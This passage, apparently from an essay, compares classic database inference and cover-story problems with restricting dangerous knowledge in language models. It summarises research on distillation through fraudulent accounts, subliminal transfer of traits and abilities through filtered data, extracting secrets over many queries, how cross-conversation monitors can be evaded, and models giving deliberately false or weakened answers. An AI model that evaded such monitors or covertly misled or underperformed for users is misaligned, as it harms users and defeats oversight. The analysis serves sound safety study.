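China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It described distillation as a common and neutral technique that American firms also use, sometimes on Chinese models. The ministry mostly disputed that the practice is wrong, and put less effort into denying that it happens. The foreign ministry also dismissed the accusations as unfounded and as smears, according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, found that Chinese organizations were using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways, and noted that distillation is not illegal. Outsiders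 have a harder time checking how much each company took, because the American developers hold the request logs.

Distillation is easy to miss when accounts are checked one at a time. Anthropic reported 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to the legal news site Lawfare. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy honest customer could also reach. The agencies therefore advised companies to compare records with one another, watch for unusual patterns of use, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. These measures resemble auditing and added noise, and they have a similar drawback, since an honest customer under suspicion gets worse answers without knowing it.

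Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued that distilled models' abilities may not hold up over time. That may be true for a company that needs a constant supply of new answers to keep up, but a student model could keep a dangerous ability after losing access to its teacher. By Denning's rule, the student should take on the label of the answers it learned from, but the original developer has no control over the student. If someone uses a verified virologist's account for distillation, the resulting model may answer people who have not been verified.

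### Hidden signals in training data

Experiments on subliminal learning suggest that a developer cannot always prevent this by checking that the training text contains nothing about the restricted subject. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a student model can pick up a trait from its teacher through text that has no apparent connection with the trait.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with several open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told a teacher model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They threw out every reply that contained anything but numbers and separators, and trained a student model on 10,000 of the rest. They then asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 prompts and collecting 100 answers to each. In the strongest result for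 wolves under the model's default instructions, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9 to 50.4 percent.

The effect was fragile. When the researchers removed the default instructions for the final test, the figure dropped to 12.9 percent. The effect also depended on the settings of LoRA, a training method that keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to them, and it disappeared when the researchers retrained all the weights. They concluded that subliminal learning was a by-product of LoRA. That conclusion was too strong, because Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since produced subliminal learning in a small model by retraining all the weights. The effect still seems to be sensitive to settings.

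Why should numbers carry a liking for wolves at all? Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights, and a simplified version is short. Let Δ be the small change in the weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each weight. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is a small positive number. The movement in the direction of Δ is proportional to

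ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

So for small enough changes, imitating the teacher on any subject either moves the student towards the trait or leaves it where it was. The argument doesn't apply to a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

Experiments mostly support this. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* tested the condition more closely, using versions of Pythia, a family of small research models. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 percent of students favoured the teacher's animal more than any control student did, and the median gain among them was 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and order of training data, 19 percent did, with a median gain of 0.8 points, although one of those students gained 61 points. A shared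 base model makes the transfer much stronger but is not strictly necessary. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also cites work in which traits passed between different models when the teacher's text covered a wide range of subjects.

Researchers disagree about what in the text carries the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites evidence that it lies in a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens, since ignoring those positions during training removes most of the effect. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) points out that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the effect. Yet when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the effect survived in Pythia models, and 5 to 36 percent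 in another model family. If frequencies alone can carry the signal, a filter that reads one sequence at a time would not detect it.

Abilities can pass between models in the same way as harmless preferences, such as a liking for wolves. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3 percent to about 95 percent. They then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, after removing any that mentioned counting letters or spelling. The student's accuracy rose to 44.1 percent, and to 59.8 percent when the training changed only certain parts of both models. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, scored 26.6 percent.

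The student could already count letters a little. In a harder test, the teacher learned an arbitrary mathematical function that no model could have seen before. When the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token, it learned part of the function, accounting for 38 percent of the variation in the results, compared with the teacher's 92 percent. It learned the format of the answers but nothing useful about the function when it trained on the text alone.

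Neither task is much like knowing virology, and a company that distils a competitor's model usually starts from a different base. The risk is greater inside one company, where a developer might train a small public model on harmless answers from a restricted model, with both descended from the same base and the full probabilities available. The developer could filter every answer correctly and still pass on some of the restricted ability. This is a covert channel in the Orange Book's broad sense, though nobody is sending anything. Like the older channels, it is a side effect of normal operation, in this case training the student to imitate the teacher.

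### Bandwidth limits when the secret is short

Moskowitz and Kang had already seen the weakness of judging a channel by its long-run rate. They imagined a channel that sends its first bit in 1 tick, the second in 2, the third in 4, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate, n/(2ⁿ − 1), falls towards zero and the channel's official capacity is zero. Yet it can send a four-bit message without error in 15 ticks. They proposed adding a "small message criterion", which would consider the length of a leaked message, the time it takes to leak and its accuracy, with stricter limits for more sensitive secrets.

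Bandwidth limits are a sensible defense against distillation. A student model needs many answers, each worth little alone, so capping each account's use makes distillation harder, provided that the developer can tell when many accounts belong to one customer. Limits may also help restrict abilities that are useful only through long exchanges, such as writing and debugging a large program.

Caps make much less sense for a dangerous fact that fits in a sentence. Someone who wants one missing step in a laboratory procedure needs a single answer, and if he has already narrowed it down to two possibilities, he needs only one bit. No cap that leaves a chatbot usable would stop him. The developer has to refuse the question or serve him a model that never learned the answer.

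## Inference and aggregation in multilevel databases and in models

People can often narrow down a secret using information they are allowed to see. Database designers have studied this since the 1970s, because a database answers questions about many records at once and users can combine the answers. *NCSC Technical Report*, a 1996 survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US government's National Computer Security Center, distinguishes two problems. The inference problem is that users deduce sensitive information from less sensitive data. The aggregation problem is that a collection of data can be more sensitive than any item in it.

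Neither inference nor aggregation is a covert channel. A covert channel needs a sender with access to the secret, but an inference uses only evidence with a low label and needs no sender. The deduction works just as well if the secret was never in the database. Better enforcement doesn't help, and Ashby and colleagues note that a system in the Orange Book's highest class does no better at preventing these problems than one in the lowest class that has mandatory access control.

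### The telephone directory and the fighter pilot

The usual example of aggregation is an intelligence agency's telephone directory. Each entry is unclassified, but the agency classifies the whole book. Ashby and colleagues ask what this protects. It might be the size of the agency, the number of people in each department, or the names of staff with special skills. If the secret is the size of one department, that department's entries alone are enough to reveal it.

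Until someone answers that question, nobody can say how many entries one person may collect. The survey illustrates the same point with an imaginary company that wants to hide which critical technologies it works on, and therefore restricts the collected list of its employees' degrees. Should the limit be ten employees, ten percent of them, or "All employees with blue eyes?" Such rules are a compromise. For example, a network operator can't treat every circuit failure as a secret, but an enemy might be able to use a list of all current failures to find the one link the network now depends on. Some researchers consider such rules fundamentally unsound.

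Inference is a weakness because it lets a user work out a fact that the rules were supposed to protect, and two records may be enough. Aggregation involves a rule that the data's owner chooses to make, often because it makes some inference harder.

*Double Blind Comparisons* (2011) gives an example with two military tables. One lists service numbers and jobs, and the other lists service numbers and medical status. Number C55-111-555 is a CF-18 fighter pilot in the first table and is four months pregnant in the second. Anyone allowed to read both tables can work out that a fighter pilot is currently unavailable for combat missions, which might matter to an enemy. To do so, the reader must already know the rule about who is fit to fly, because neither table contains it.

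### Raising labels and restricting queries

When the sensitive part is the link between two items, a fairly clean remedy is to move the link into a separate table with a higher label. In the pilot's case, the personnel office and the clinic could use different identifying numbers, with a Secret table to convert one into the other. But staff without a Secret clearance could then no longer match the records, even for a good reason.

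Otherwise the designer can raise the labels of some of the evidence. Suppose four combinations of records are sensitive: {A, B, C}, {A, C, F}, {D, F, Y, Z} and {E, F, G, H}. Raising only A and F breaks up all four, since each contains at least one of the two. But some users may need A and F for their work, and a designer can't raise the label of something that is already public. It is also NP-complete to find the labels that block certain kinds of inference while keeping as much data as possible available, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. The extreme remedy is the Air Force's old approach of clearing every user for everything, which ends the inference problem but over-classifies most of the data.

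Restricting queries leaves the labels alone and limits what users can ask. Dobkin, Jones and Lipton (1979), in *Secure Databases*, showed how little this can achieve. Their example has nine political donors, C₁ to C₉. Users can't look up a single donor, but can ask for the total given by certain groups of three, such as the steel companies or the donors from the Northeast. There are twelve such totals. In thousands of dollars, the sugar companies (C₄, C₅ and C₆) gave 120 and the Northeast (C₁, C₄ and C₅) gave 90, so

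C₆ − C₁ = 120 − 90 = 30.

Subtracting other totals in the same way expresses every donation in terms of C₁. For example, C₂ = 480 − 5C₁, C₅ = 144 − 2C₁ and C₈ = 480 − 2C₁. These three are the Republican donors, who gave 564 between them. Therefore

1,104 − 9C₁ = 564, and C₁ = 60.

The user can then calculate all the other donations, although none of the twelve totals reveals any of them alone.

### Query auditing and noise

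Whether a query is safe therefore depends on what the user has already asked. Dobkin and colleagues proved that a system that takes this into account can offer some protection. Suppose every query must add up exactly k values, no two queries may share more than r of them, and the user knows m values beforehand. Discovering another value then takes at least

1 + (k − m − 1)/r

queries. With groups of 20, an overlap of at most two and no prior knowledge, the minimum is 11. A database that stops each user after ten queries is safe from this particular attack. It is also annoying to use, because a researcher comparing similar groups needs totals that overlap, and may well need more than ten.

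The LOCK Data Views project tried to build query auditing into a multilevel database. The system recorded which files were used to answer low-level users' queries. Once a user had received answers drawn from enough files to deduce a protected fact, it raised the label of the result, the file or the user's session. Ashby and colleagues note that the method may be too cumbersome for practical use, catches only some kinds of inference, and requires someone to decide how long to keep the records. It also misses inferences that users make by pooling their answers.

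Adding noise makes answers less exact. The US Census Bureau makes a separate public file from a random sample of its records. It removes names and exact addresses, drops extreme cases, merges some records, and rounds numbers or inserts false entries. This works well for statistics but would be useless to a flight dispatcher who needs to know whether a particular pilot can fly today.

### Polyinstantiation and cover stories

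A refusal can reveal that a secret exists, as with the file named "agents". Cuppens and Gabillon (2014), in *Cover Story Management*, imagine an employee named Dupont whose salary of 2,000 is Secret. If the database refuses to show an uncleared user this figure, the user learns that Dupont has a secret salary. If that fact is also Secret, the administrator can enter an unclassified salary of 1,500 as a cover story, which Cuppens and Gabillon call a lie.

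The database now has two values for one salary, and the user's clearance determines which one they see. Keeping several versions of a record under the same name, distinguished by label, is called polyinstantiation. Blaustein, Jajodia and colleagues (1996), in *NCSC Technical Report*, illustrate it with Flight 007, whose cargo is alien spacecraft debris. Only people with Top Secret clearance see that entry. The ground crew are cleared to Secret and see "weather balloon debris". A blank entry would have made them curious, since they may know the cargo's size and weight and may even watch people load it.

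Polyinstantiation also happens without any intent to deceive. If an uncleared user enters a ship whose name is already in a Secret row, the system adds a second row because it can neither refuse the entry safely nor overwrite the first row. Blaustein and colleagues show how a table of starships might look after a few such entries.

| Starship | Objective | Destination | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | Spying | Talos | Top Secret |
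| Enterprise | Exploration | Rigel | Secret |
| Defiant | Repair | Talos | Secret |
| Defiant | (blank) | Talos | Unclassified |
| Enterprise | Exploration | Talos | Unclassified |

The Enterprise is really on a Secret mission to spy at Rigel. One operator entered the spying at Top Secret by mistake, and another entered the destination at Secret, so no row has both facts right. The two rows for the Defiant describe two different ships with the same name. If Talos comes under attack, even an officer who can see the whole table cannot tell which ships are nearby, because true entries, cover stories and mistakes look alike. Cuppens and Gabillon would fix part of this problem with a classified list of which entries are cover stories.

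A cover story can also help someone find the secret. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a paper that the NSA released in 2011, describes an organization, XYZ, whose specialty in Russian is Confidential. Uncleared users see the specialty as "Language", along with the real telephone number, which makes the record plausible and useful. But an unclassified phone book connects the number to employees, and another table lists what those employees studied, so a user could infer that the specialty is Russian. The paper's solution is a second cover story for the telephone number, but a false number would presumably be useless to anyone who needed to call XYZ.

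### Outside knowledge

Dorothy Denning described the inference problem with three sets: the data a user may see, the data hidden from that user, and everything the user knows. The problem arises whenever the user knows any of the hidden data. A designer can list the visible and hidden data, but has no list of what each user has learned from newspapers, colleagues or other databases.

Matching a carefully cleaned database with other records can still reveal who is in it. *Double Blind Comparisons* cites Sweeney's finding that date of birth, five-digit postcode and sex together identify about 87 percent of people in the United States. Sweeney used these details to find the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in supposedly anonymous data. Checking the medical database alone would not have shown which other records somebody could match it with.

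Ashby and colleagues take from the researcher Marks a guarantee for a narrower case, where both the clue and the secret are in the database. If some records fit the clue but not the secret, a user can't infer the secret from the clue with certainty, no matter what else they know. For example, if some pregnant pilots in the database were still on combat duty, pregnancy would not prove that a pilot was unavailable. But the guarantee doesn't help against a user who needs to be only 90 percent sure, or when the secret isn't stored in the database. According to the survey, a general solution is impossible because no system can account for outside knowledge and human reasoning.

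### A model supplies the knowledge and the reasoning

Database users have to supply their own outside knowledge and draw their own conclusions, but a language model can do both for them. Someone who sees the pilot's two records but knows nothing about military flying can ask a model what the records imply. People with access to databases probably missed many inferences because they lacked the expertise or patience, and a model removes much of that accidental protection.

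The main tool designers use to find inference problems in a multilevel database doesn't work on a language model. DISSECT, a program from the research institute SRI International, read the list of a database's tables and columns and looked for pairs of tables connected by two routes with different labels. The designer could then raise a label on the lower route. A language model has no tables or columns to inspect, and its facts are spread through the weights. A developer can ask it questions and examine its answers, but nobody can list all the routes by which it might reach a conclusion.

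Controlling inference is easier when the sensitive facts are in the prompt instead of the weights. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) tested models playing characters who had missed part of a scene. The models often used facts their characters could not have known. Asking a model to first list what the character could perceive did not reliably help, and in 39 to 93 percent of cases, six models included speech the character had not heard.

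A separate system that already had information on what each character could perceive did much better. It replaced each hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Across the open-weight models, this reduced the use of hidden facts from 60.7 percentage points to zero, with almost no effect on the use of permitted ones. Deleting the event also stopped the leak, but characters then mentioned its observable part in only 32 percent of replies, compared with 100 percent when the event was replaced. The edited scene resembles a cleaned version of a classified document, and the method works because someone can identify the secret sentence and rewrite it.

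A more radical idea is to train a model that stores less factual knowledge. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) replaces the names of people, places and events with placeholders throughout the training text, so that the model can't connect facts to them. The same procedure hides the names in each question and restores them in the answer. This might suit an assistant that should rely only on the documents it is given. It would do less to restrict knowledge of a field such as virology, much of which concerns methods and mechanisms that aren't tied to named people or places.

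### Facts left out of the training data

Keeping information out of a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't reveal it. A database user can infer a secret that isn't in the database, and a model can similarly infer in training something it never read.

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances between well-known cities and a place named only "City 50337". One example put it 16,900 km from Sydney. The researchers never identified the place as Paris in the training examples, used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, and added small errors to the distances. In principle, three exact distances are enough to locate the city, because each places it on a circle, two circles usually cross at two points, and the third shows which point is right.

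The model had to do something equivalent during training, from 5,045 separate examples per city. It then answered questions about which country City 50337 was in and what people ate there, without seeing the distances again or writing out any reasoning. Over ten training runs with five hidden cities, it consistently did better than a baseline that used the same questions with the names shuffled. When the researchers put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of training on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed, which suggests that the trained model had inferred the answer during training rather than while replying.

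Other models inferred how biased a coin was from individual flips, or defined a function from only pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task used to compare them. But the results were unreliable, and the models never learned some of the functions. The identity of City 50337 was also fairly easy to infer, because GPT-3.5 already had a great deal of information about Paris and only had to connect it with a new name.

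Later studies have found related kinds of inference. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes experiments by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to pick risky options could describe themselves as risky without having been given that description. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) examines models that used facts from earlier training to draw conclusions about later training data.

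These experiments added a small amount of training to a finished model. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, instead withheld material from the start. They trained chess models only on games in which nobody was ever in check, then tested them on the first check in games they had not seen. These models ranked the move actually played highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68 percent of games, compared with 68 to 71 percent for models with normal training.

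That comparison is flattering because it covers only legal moves. In a related test, a model received games containing checks as input but was not trained on how to reply to them. It was good at choosing between moves that escaped check, but it had largely not learned that escaping is compulsory. It put 48 percent of its probability on moves that ignored the check, compared with 2 percent for a normal model.

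Marosi and Antal also trained a model with seven billion weights on text in which documents about the programming language Rust were cut to 3 percent of their usual share. It predicted Rust terms correctly 52 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an unfiltered model of the same general ability, and 18 percent of its Rust programs compiled, compared with 45 percent. But when the researchers put the missing documents back, the model closed half the gap in predicting terms after training on 2.1 percent as much text as the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch.

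The same happened with capital cities. Two models of the same size were trained on text that named countries' capitals, but not to predict those names. When they were then trained to predict the names, starting from the last checkpoint, they reached the target accuracy with 1.8 and 1.1 percent of the text needed from scratch. One of them needed 12 times as much text to learn a scrambled list of countries and capitals as to learn the correct pairs, so it must already have learned something about the correct ones.

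Omission probably works best for facts that have little connection to other facts, such as an agent's real name. An ability that follows from general principles is harder to withhold, because the model still learns those principles from the rest of its training data. Most dual-use knowledge follows at least partly from such principles.

### Measuring leakage over many answers

Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed a way to measure how much one piece of data x reveals about another, y. Let H(y) be the uncertainty about y in bits, and Hₓ(y) the uncertainty that remains once the user knows x. Then

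INFER(x → y) = (H(y) − Hₓ(y)) / H(y).

The measure is 0 if x reveals nothing about y and 1 if it reveals everything. For example, if a secret has eight equally likely values, the uncertainty is 3 bits. An answer that leaves two values possible reduces the uncertainty to 1 bit, so the measure is 2/3. Denning and Morgenstern admitted that Hₓ(y) is usually impossible to calculate, and that the measure ignores how much work an inference takes. By this measure, an encrypted message usually reveals its contents completely, since a user could try every key. Ignoring effort matters less when a model can do much of the reasoning.

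Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, apply the same idea to a series of answers from a language model. If each answer leaks I bits about a hidden property, finding that property with a chance of error ε takes at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries. With a leak of 0.01 bits per answer, getting the error down to one in a thousand takes about 1,000 queries, and one in a million takes about 2,000. A leak ten times as large reduces both numbers to a tenth. A developer therefore gains a lot from making each answer leak less, while a user can become much more certain with only a moderate number of extra questions.

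In experiments with seven models, attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only the model's answers, about a hundred when they also saw its probabilities, and a few dozen when they saw all its reasoning. This is a strong reason to hide the probabilities and reasoning of a model that holds secrets.

A model's answers can leak a secret without mentioning it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) models this as a game in which a model has a secret in its prompt, and an adversary sends it k ordinary messages and then guesses whether some statement about the secret is true. The adversary knows the model and what its prompts are generally like, so it can learn how different secrets change the model's harmless replies. Under Goguen and Meseguer's definition, such a model fails noninterference even if it never discusses the secret.

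A user may be able to infer the answer to a forbidden question from the answers to permitted ones. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) proposes limiting the total information that a model's answers can leak about forbidden subjects, and shows that such a limit trades off against the usefulness of the answers.

### Monitoring across many requests

The closest thing to query auditing for a language model is a monitor that checks each new message together with the user's whole history. It could detect when a series of requests adds up to one the model would refuse. It could also reduce over-blocking, because a virologist's earlier questions may make an alarming request look like routine work.

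A monitor that tracks a model's answers across conversations has the same drawbacks as LOCK Data Views, and some new ones. Database queries are written in a formal language, so a system can calculate exactly which records two answers share. Dobkin and colleagues' proof depends on counting that overlap. Two conversations in ordinary English have no equivalent count, so the monitor has to estimate what all the answers reveal together. That may require a model about as capable in the subject as the one being monitored.

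The monitor also has no record of what the user learned elsewhere, such as from a textbook or another company's model. In the game from *Inadvertent Context Leakage*, the adversary first studies a public copy of the model by querying it. Only the model's provider sees those queries, so the organization whose assistant holds the secret sees just the k ordinary messages.

Tracking users' requests over time also reduces their privacy. When a ministry audits its staff's database queries, the employees know about the rules and are mostly asking about work, whereas people ask chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. Keeping a longer history makes it harder for an adversary to escape notice by spreading requests over several months, but the developer then stores more private material, which staff could read and hackers could steal.

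Even a good monitor would make many mistakes. Suppose a service has ten million users, of whom 100 are trying to assemble something dangerous. A monitor that catches all 100 and wrongly flags one honest user in a thousand will flag about 10,100 people, 99 percent of them innocent. If employees review each case, they will read the private conversations of some 10,000 people who did nothing wrong.

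A developer could keep a running risk score and delete the conversations. That would protect users' privacy better, but nobody could check whether the score was fair, or search old records after discovering a new kind of attack. It may be better to keep long histories only for accounts that can use the most sensitive capabilities, whose owners could agree to monitoring in return for access. Everyone else would get a more restricted model with less monitoring. Patient users could still collect permitted answers from that model, so its answers would have to be safe enough in combination.

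### False and weakened answers

A model could also give suspicious users a cover story, either by answering falsely or by performing worse than it can. The US agencies' advice to alter the answers given to suspected distillers is a mild version of this.

The original reason for cover stories mostly doesn't apply to general-purpose models. The administrator lied about Dupont's salary because a refusal would have revealed that there was a secret. It is already widely known that large models have learned some virology, so a refusal to discuss part of it reveals very little. The reason does apply to a company's assistant that has read about a planned merger, since refusing to discuss one particular company could confirm a rumor. The assistant could avoid lying by declining all questions about mergers, whether or not there is anything to hide, but some harmless questions would then go unanswered.

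*Inference and Cover Stories* distinguishes lies from sanitized information. Describing a cargo of weapons as food is a lie, while describing electronic equipment as "equipment" is true but vague. A model sanitizes information honestly when it gives a general explanation and says that it is leaving out the details. If it leaves them out without saying so, every sentence may be true, but the user will wrongly believe that this is the best answer available.

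Deliberately giving users false information does more damage in a chatbot than in a military database. People with the right clearance can see the real database entry and correct a colleague who is about to act on the false one, but a chatbot's user generally has only the one answer. If the monitor mistakenly flags an honest virologist, she may waste months on a false result or make her laboratory less safe. Testers it flags would underestimate what the model can do.

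Lies are also hard to keep consistent. XYZ's cover story failed because of one true telephone number. A model would have to give compatible false answers to every related question, however the user worded it. Someone who asks twice, or checks with another model, may spot a contradiction and learn which subject the developer wants to hide.

If users find out that a developer lets its model give deliberately false answers, they will have reason to doubt the model's other answers. Like the officer looking at the starship table, they would be unable to tell a cover story from an ordinary mistake, and language models already make many mistakes. The developer could keep a private record of the false answers, like Cuppens and Gabillon's list of cover stories, so that it could at least warn people it had misled by mistake. An open refusal is usually better, because an honest user then knows that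 something is missing and can appeal or ask someone else.

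## Government compartments and over-classification

Mandatory access control enforces whatever labels it is given. If the ministry marked its supply schedule Top Secret by mistake, the system would enforce that label, and Ben could no longer order supplies. In the US government, people choose the labels, and they have long been accused of classifying too much information.

### Who classifies, and how

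The Information Security Oversight Office's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) describes two ways in which information becomes classified. (The office is a small part of the National Archives that inspects other agencies.) One is an original decision, the first made about a piece of information. An official whose authority comes from the President, directly or by delegation, judges that disclosure could damage national security, chooses a level, and records the decision in a classification guide.

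Everyone else classifies derivatively, which means that people with clearances can generally summarize, copy or reuse classified material but must carry its labels over to the new document. A memo based on one Secret and one Top Secret report becomes Top Secret, so the writer is computing Denning's join by hand. Writers also mark each paragraph separately, which makes it easier to release the harmless ones later.

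Sensitive compartmented information mostly concerns intelligence sources and methods. To see it, a reader needs approval for the compartment, must sign a separate secrecy agreement, and usually has to read the material in a specially protected room. Special access programmes similarly restrict information about things like an unannounced aircraft. Only a few senior officials can create one, and only when the normal rules for that classification level would not give enough protection.

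Nuclear data, by contrast, is restricted without any official having to decide to classify it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has released it. Read literally, the act covers even data that a physicist with no clearance works out on her own, which is why people call such data "born secret".

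This rule labels information by subject instead of origin, so it covers a case that Denning's join misses. A bomb design that a model worked out from public papers would be restricted as soon as it existed.

### The Progressive case

In 1979 the government tried to enforce the born-secret rule against *The Progressive*, a political magazine. Howard Morland, a freelance writer with little scientific training and no clearance, had written an article for it explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wanted to show that secrecy was keeping the public out of the debate about nuclear weapons. His information came from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that the article contained restricted data, and the government sued to stop publication.

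The government argued that public facts could become secret once combined, which is the aggregation problem. The magazine replied that anyone could repeat Morland's research. Judge Robert Warren accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He granted an injunction in March, reasoning that the risk of nuclear war from wrongly allowing publication outweighed the harm to press freedom from wrongly blocking it.

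The injunction lasted about six months. The government had declassified a report on weapon design by mistake, and a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found it in the public library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Then Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied nuclear weapons as a hobby, described similar ideas in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. A Madison paper printed the letter on September 16, and the government dropped its case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November. No higher court decided whether the government can keep a private person's own conclusions secret.

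By suing, the government revealed that the design was probably at least partly right. Hansen's letter also showed that Morland was not the only amateur who could piece together such a design. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb, but a country that had used it would have no reason to say so.

A language model is trained on far more text than Morland read and can combine sources much faster. Labeling by subject deals with that risk, but it also restricts a lot of harmless material. The act's wording about nuclear energy, for example, covers much that a power-station engineer needs to know, and the government has had to release that information category by category.

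### Evidence of over-classification

A commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported in 1997 that secrecy is a form of government regulation, unusual because the public cannot know its extent or content. The commission wanted Congress to establish the classification system in law. It also argued that the government would protect its real secrets better if it had fewer of them, because people stop respecting a label they see on trivial documents.

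The 9/11 Commission described the harm that withholding information can do. In early 2000 the CIA learned that two al-Qaeda members had links to the United States: Khalid al-Mihdhar had a US visa, and Nawaf al-Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man was on the government's watchlist until August 2001, and the FBI did not find them in time. Both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon on September 11. This was mainly a failure to share information between agencies, not with the public. But the commission found in its 2004 report that the same incentives led to both poor sharing and over-classification. Officials risked punishment for sharing information, and nobody had to bear the long-term consequences of over-classifying it. Thomas Kean, the commission's chairman, later said that three quarters of the classified material he had read should not have been classified.

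ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported a claim by Eagleson, a campaigner on the attacks, that US authorities had withheld intelligence from the commission, including evidence seized by British authorities at the FBI's request. He argued that such secrecy feeds conspiracy theories.

The volume of classification is better documented than how much of it is unnecessary. The figures below come from the Information Security Oversight Office's *Report to the President 2004* and from Price's summaries of the office's later reports, published in 2015 in *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President (FY2014)* and in 2017 in *National Archives*.

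| Fiscal year | Original decisions | Derivative decisions | Derivative decisions per original one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 351,150 | 15,294,087 | 44 |
| 2014 | 46,800 | 77,515,636 | 1,656 |
| 2016 | 39,240 | 55,206,368 | 1,407 |

The count of derivative decisions rose partly because the office told agencies in 2009 to count emails and other electronic documents more fully. The fall in original decisions fits a fall in the number of people authorized to make them, from 4,007 in 2004 to 1,661 in 2024. Even so, the office thinks many of those 1,661 do not need the authority.

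The classification system cost the government more than $18.39 billion in fiscal 2017 (Price, 2018, *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President*). That figure includes the cost of protecting information that everyone agrees should be secret. Mark Bradley, then director of the Information Security Oversight Office, warned that without reform "something is going to snap" (FCW, 2018, *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system*). Agencies reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024, but the office could not tell whether spending had changed that much or agencies had counted it differently.

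None of these figures measures how much information is over-classified. In 2024 the office's inspectors found errors in 34 percent of the 161 classified documents they examined, but the most common error was a missing list of sources. Kean's estimate of three quarters was his impression as a reader. There is wide agreement that over-classification is a serious problem, and the Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress* lists it as a focus of the board's work in 2025. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) calls it "rampant" and argues that it leaves the public and lawmakers without the means to judge whether government actions are lawful or effective.

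### Why officials classify too much

A simple calculation shows the incentive. Let p be the probability that releasing a document would do harm. Let L be what the official would personally suffer after a harmful release, and c what she would suffer for classifying a harmless document. If she considers only her own interests, she classifies when pL > (1 − p)c, which is the same as

p > c / (L + c).

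An official who faces no penalty for classifying a document needlessly will classify it however small the risk. The executive order on classification allows penalties for needless marking and tells officials not to classify when they have significant doubt about the need to. In practice, such penalties are extremely rare, while a leak can end a career or lead to prison.

Vague instructions make this worse. The Information Security Oversight Office reviewed nine classification guides in 2024 and found problems in eight. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or left too much to the reader's judgment, and readers have every incentive to choose the higher label. At one agency, none of the employees inspectors interviewed knew the guide existed.

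Few people check old labels. Agencies reported the equivalent of 1,384 full-time staff working on declassification in 2024, about one for every 40,000 derivative decisions made in 2016. Of these, 539 handled freedom-of-information requests, and only 45 did systematic reviews. The Defense Department introduced a new system in November 2026 to manage its growing volume of classified material, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026). Software can help people mark documents consistently, but it can also copy unnecessary labels more quickly.

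The same calculation shows why officials have a good argument for caution. Here L becomes H, the harm to the country, and c becomes S, the harm to the public from a needless secret. Officials should then classify a document whenever p is greater than S / (H + S). If a harmful release does 99 times as much harm as a needless secret, that threshold is 1 percent. Most of the documents that officials were right to classify could then be harmless to release, so Kean might have had the same impression even if the system was working properly.

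Officials also point out that a reader may not see why a document is sensitive. A dull report can identify an informant if only three people attended the meeting it describes. The government also can't take back a document once it is public, as it discovered with the report at Los Alamos.

This argument is convincing for an informant's name. It is much weaker when secrecy is itself dangerous, as it was in 2001 when the FBI needed the CIA's information, and it doesn't justify keeping a label after the risk has passed.

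### Over-blocking by AI models

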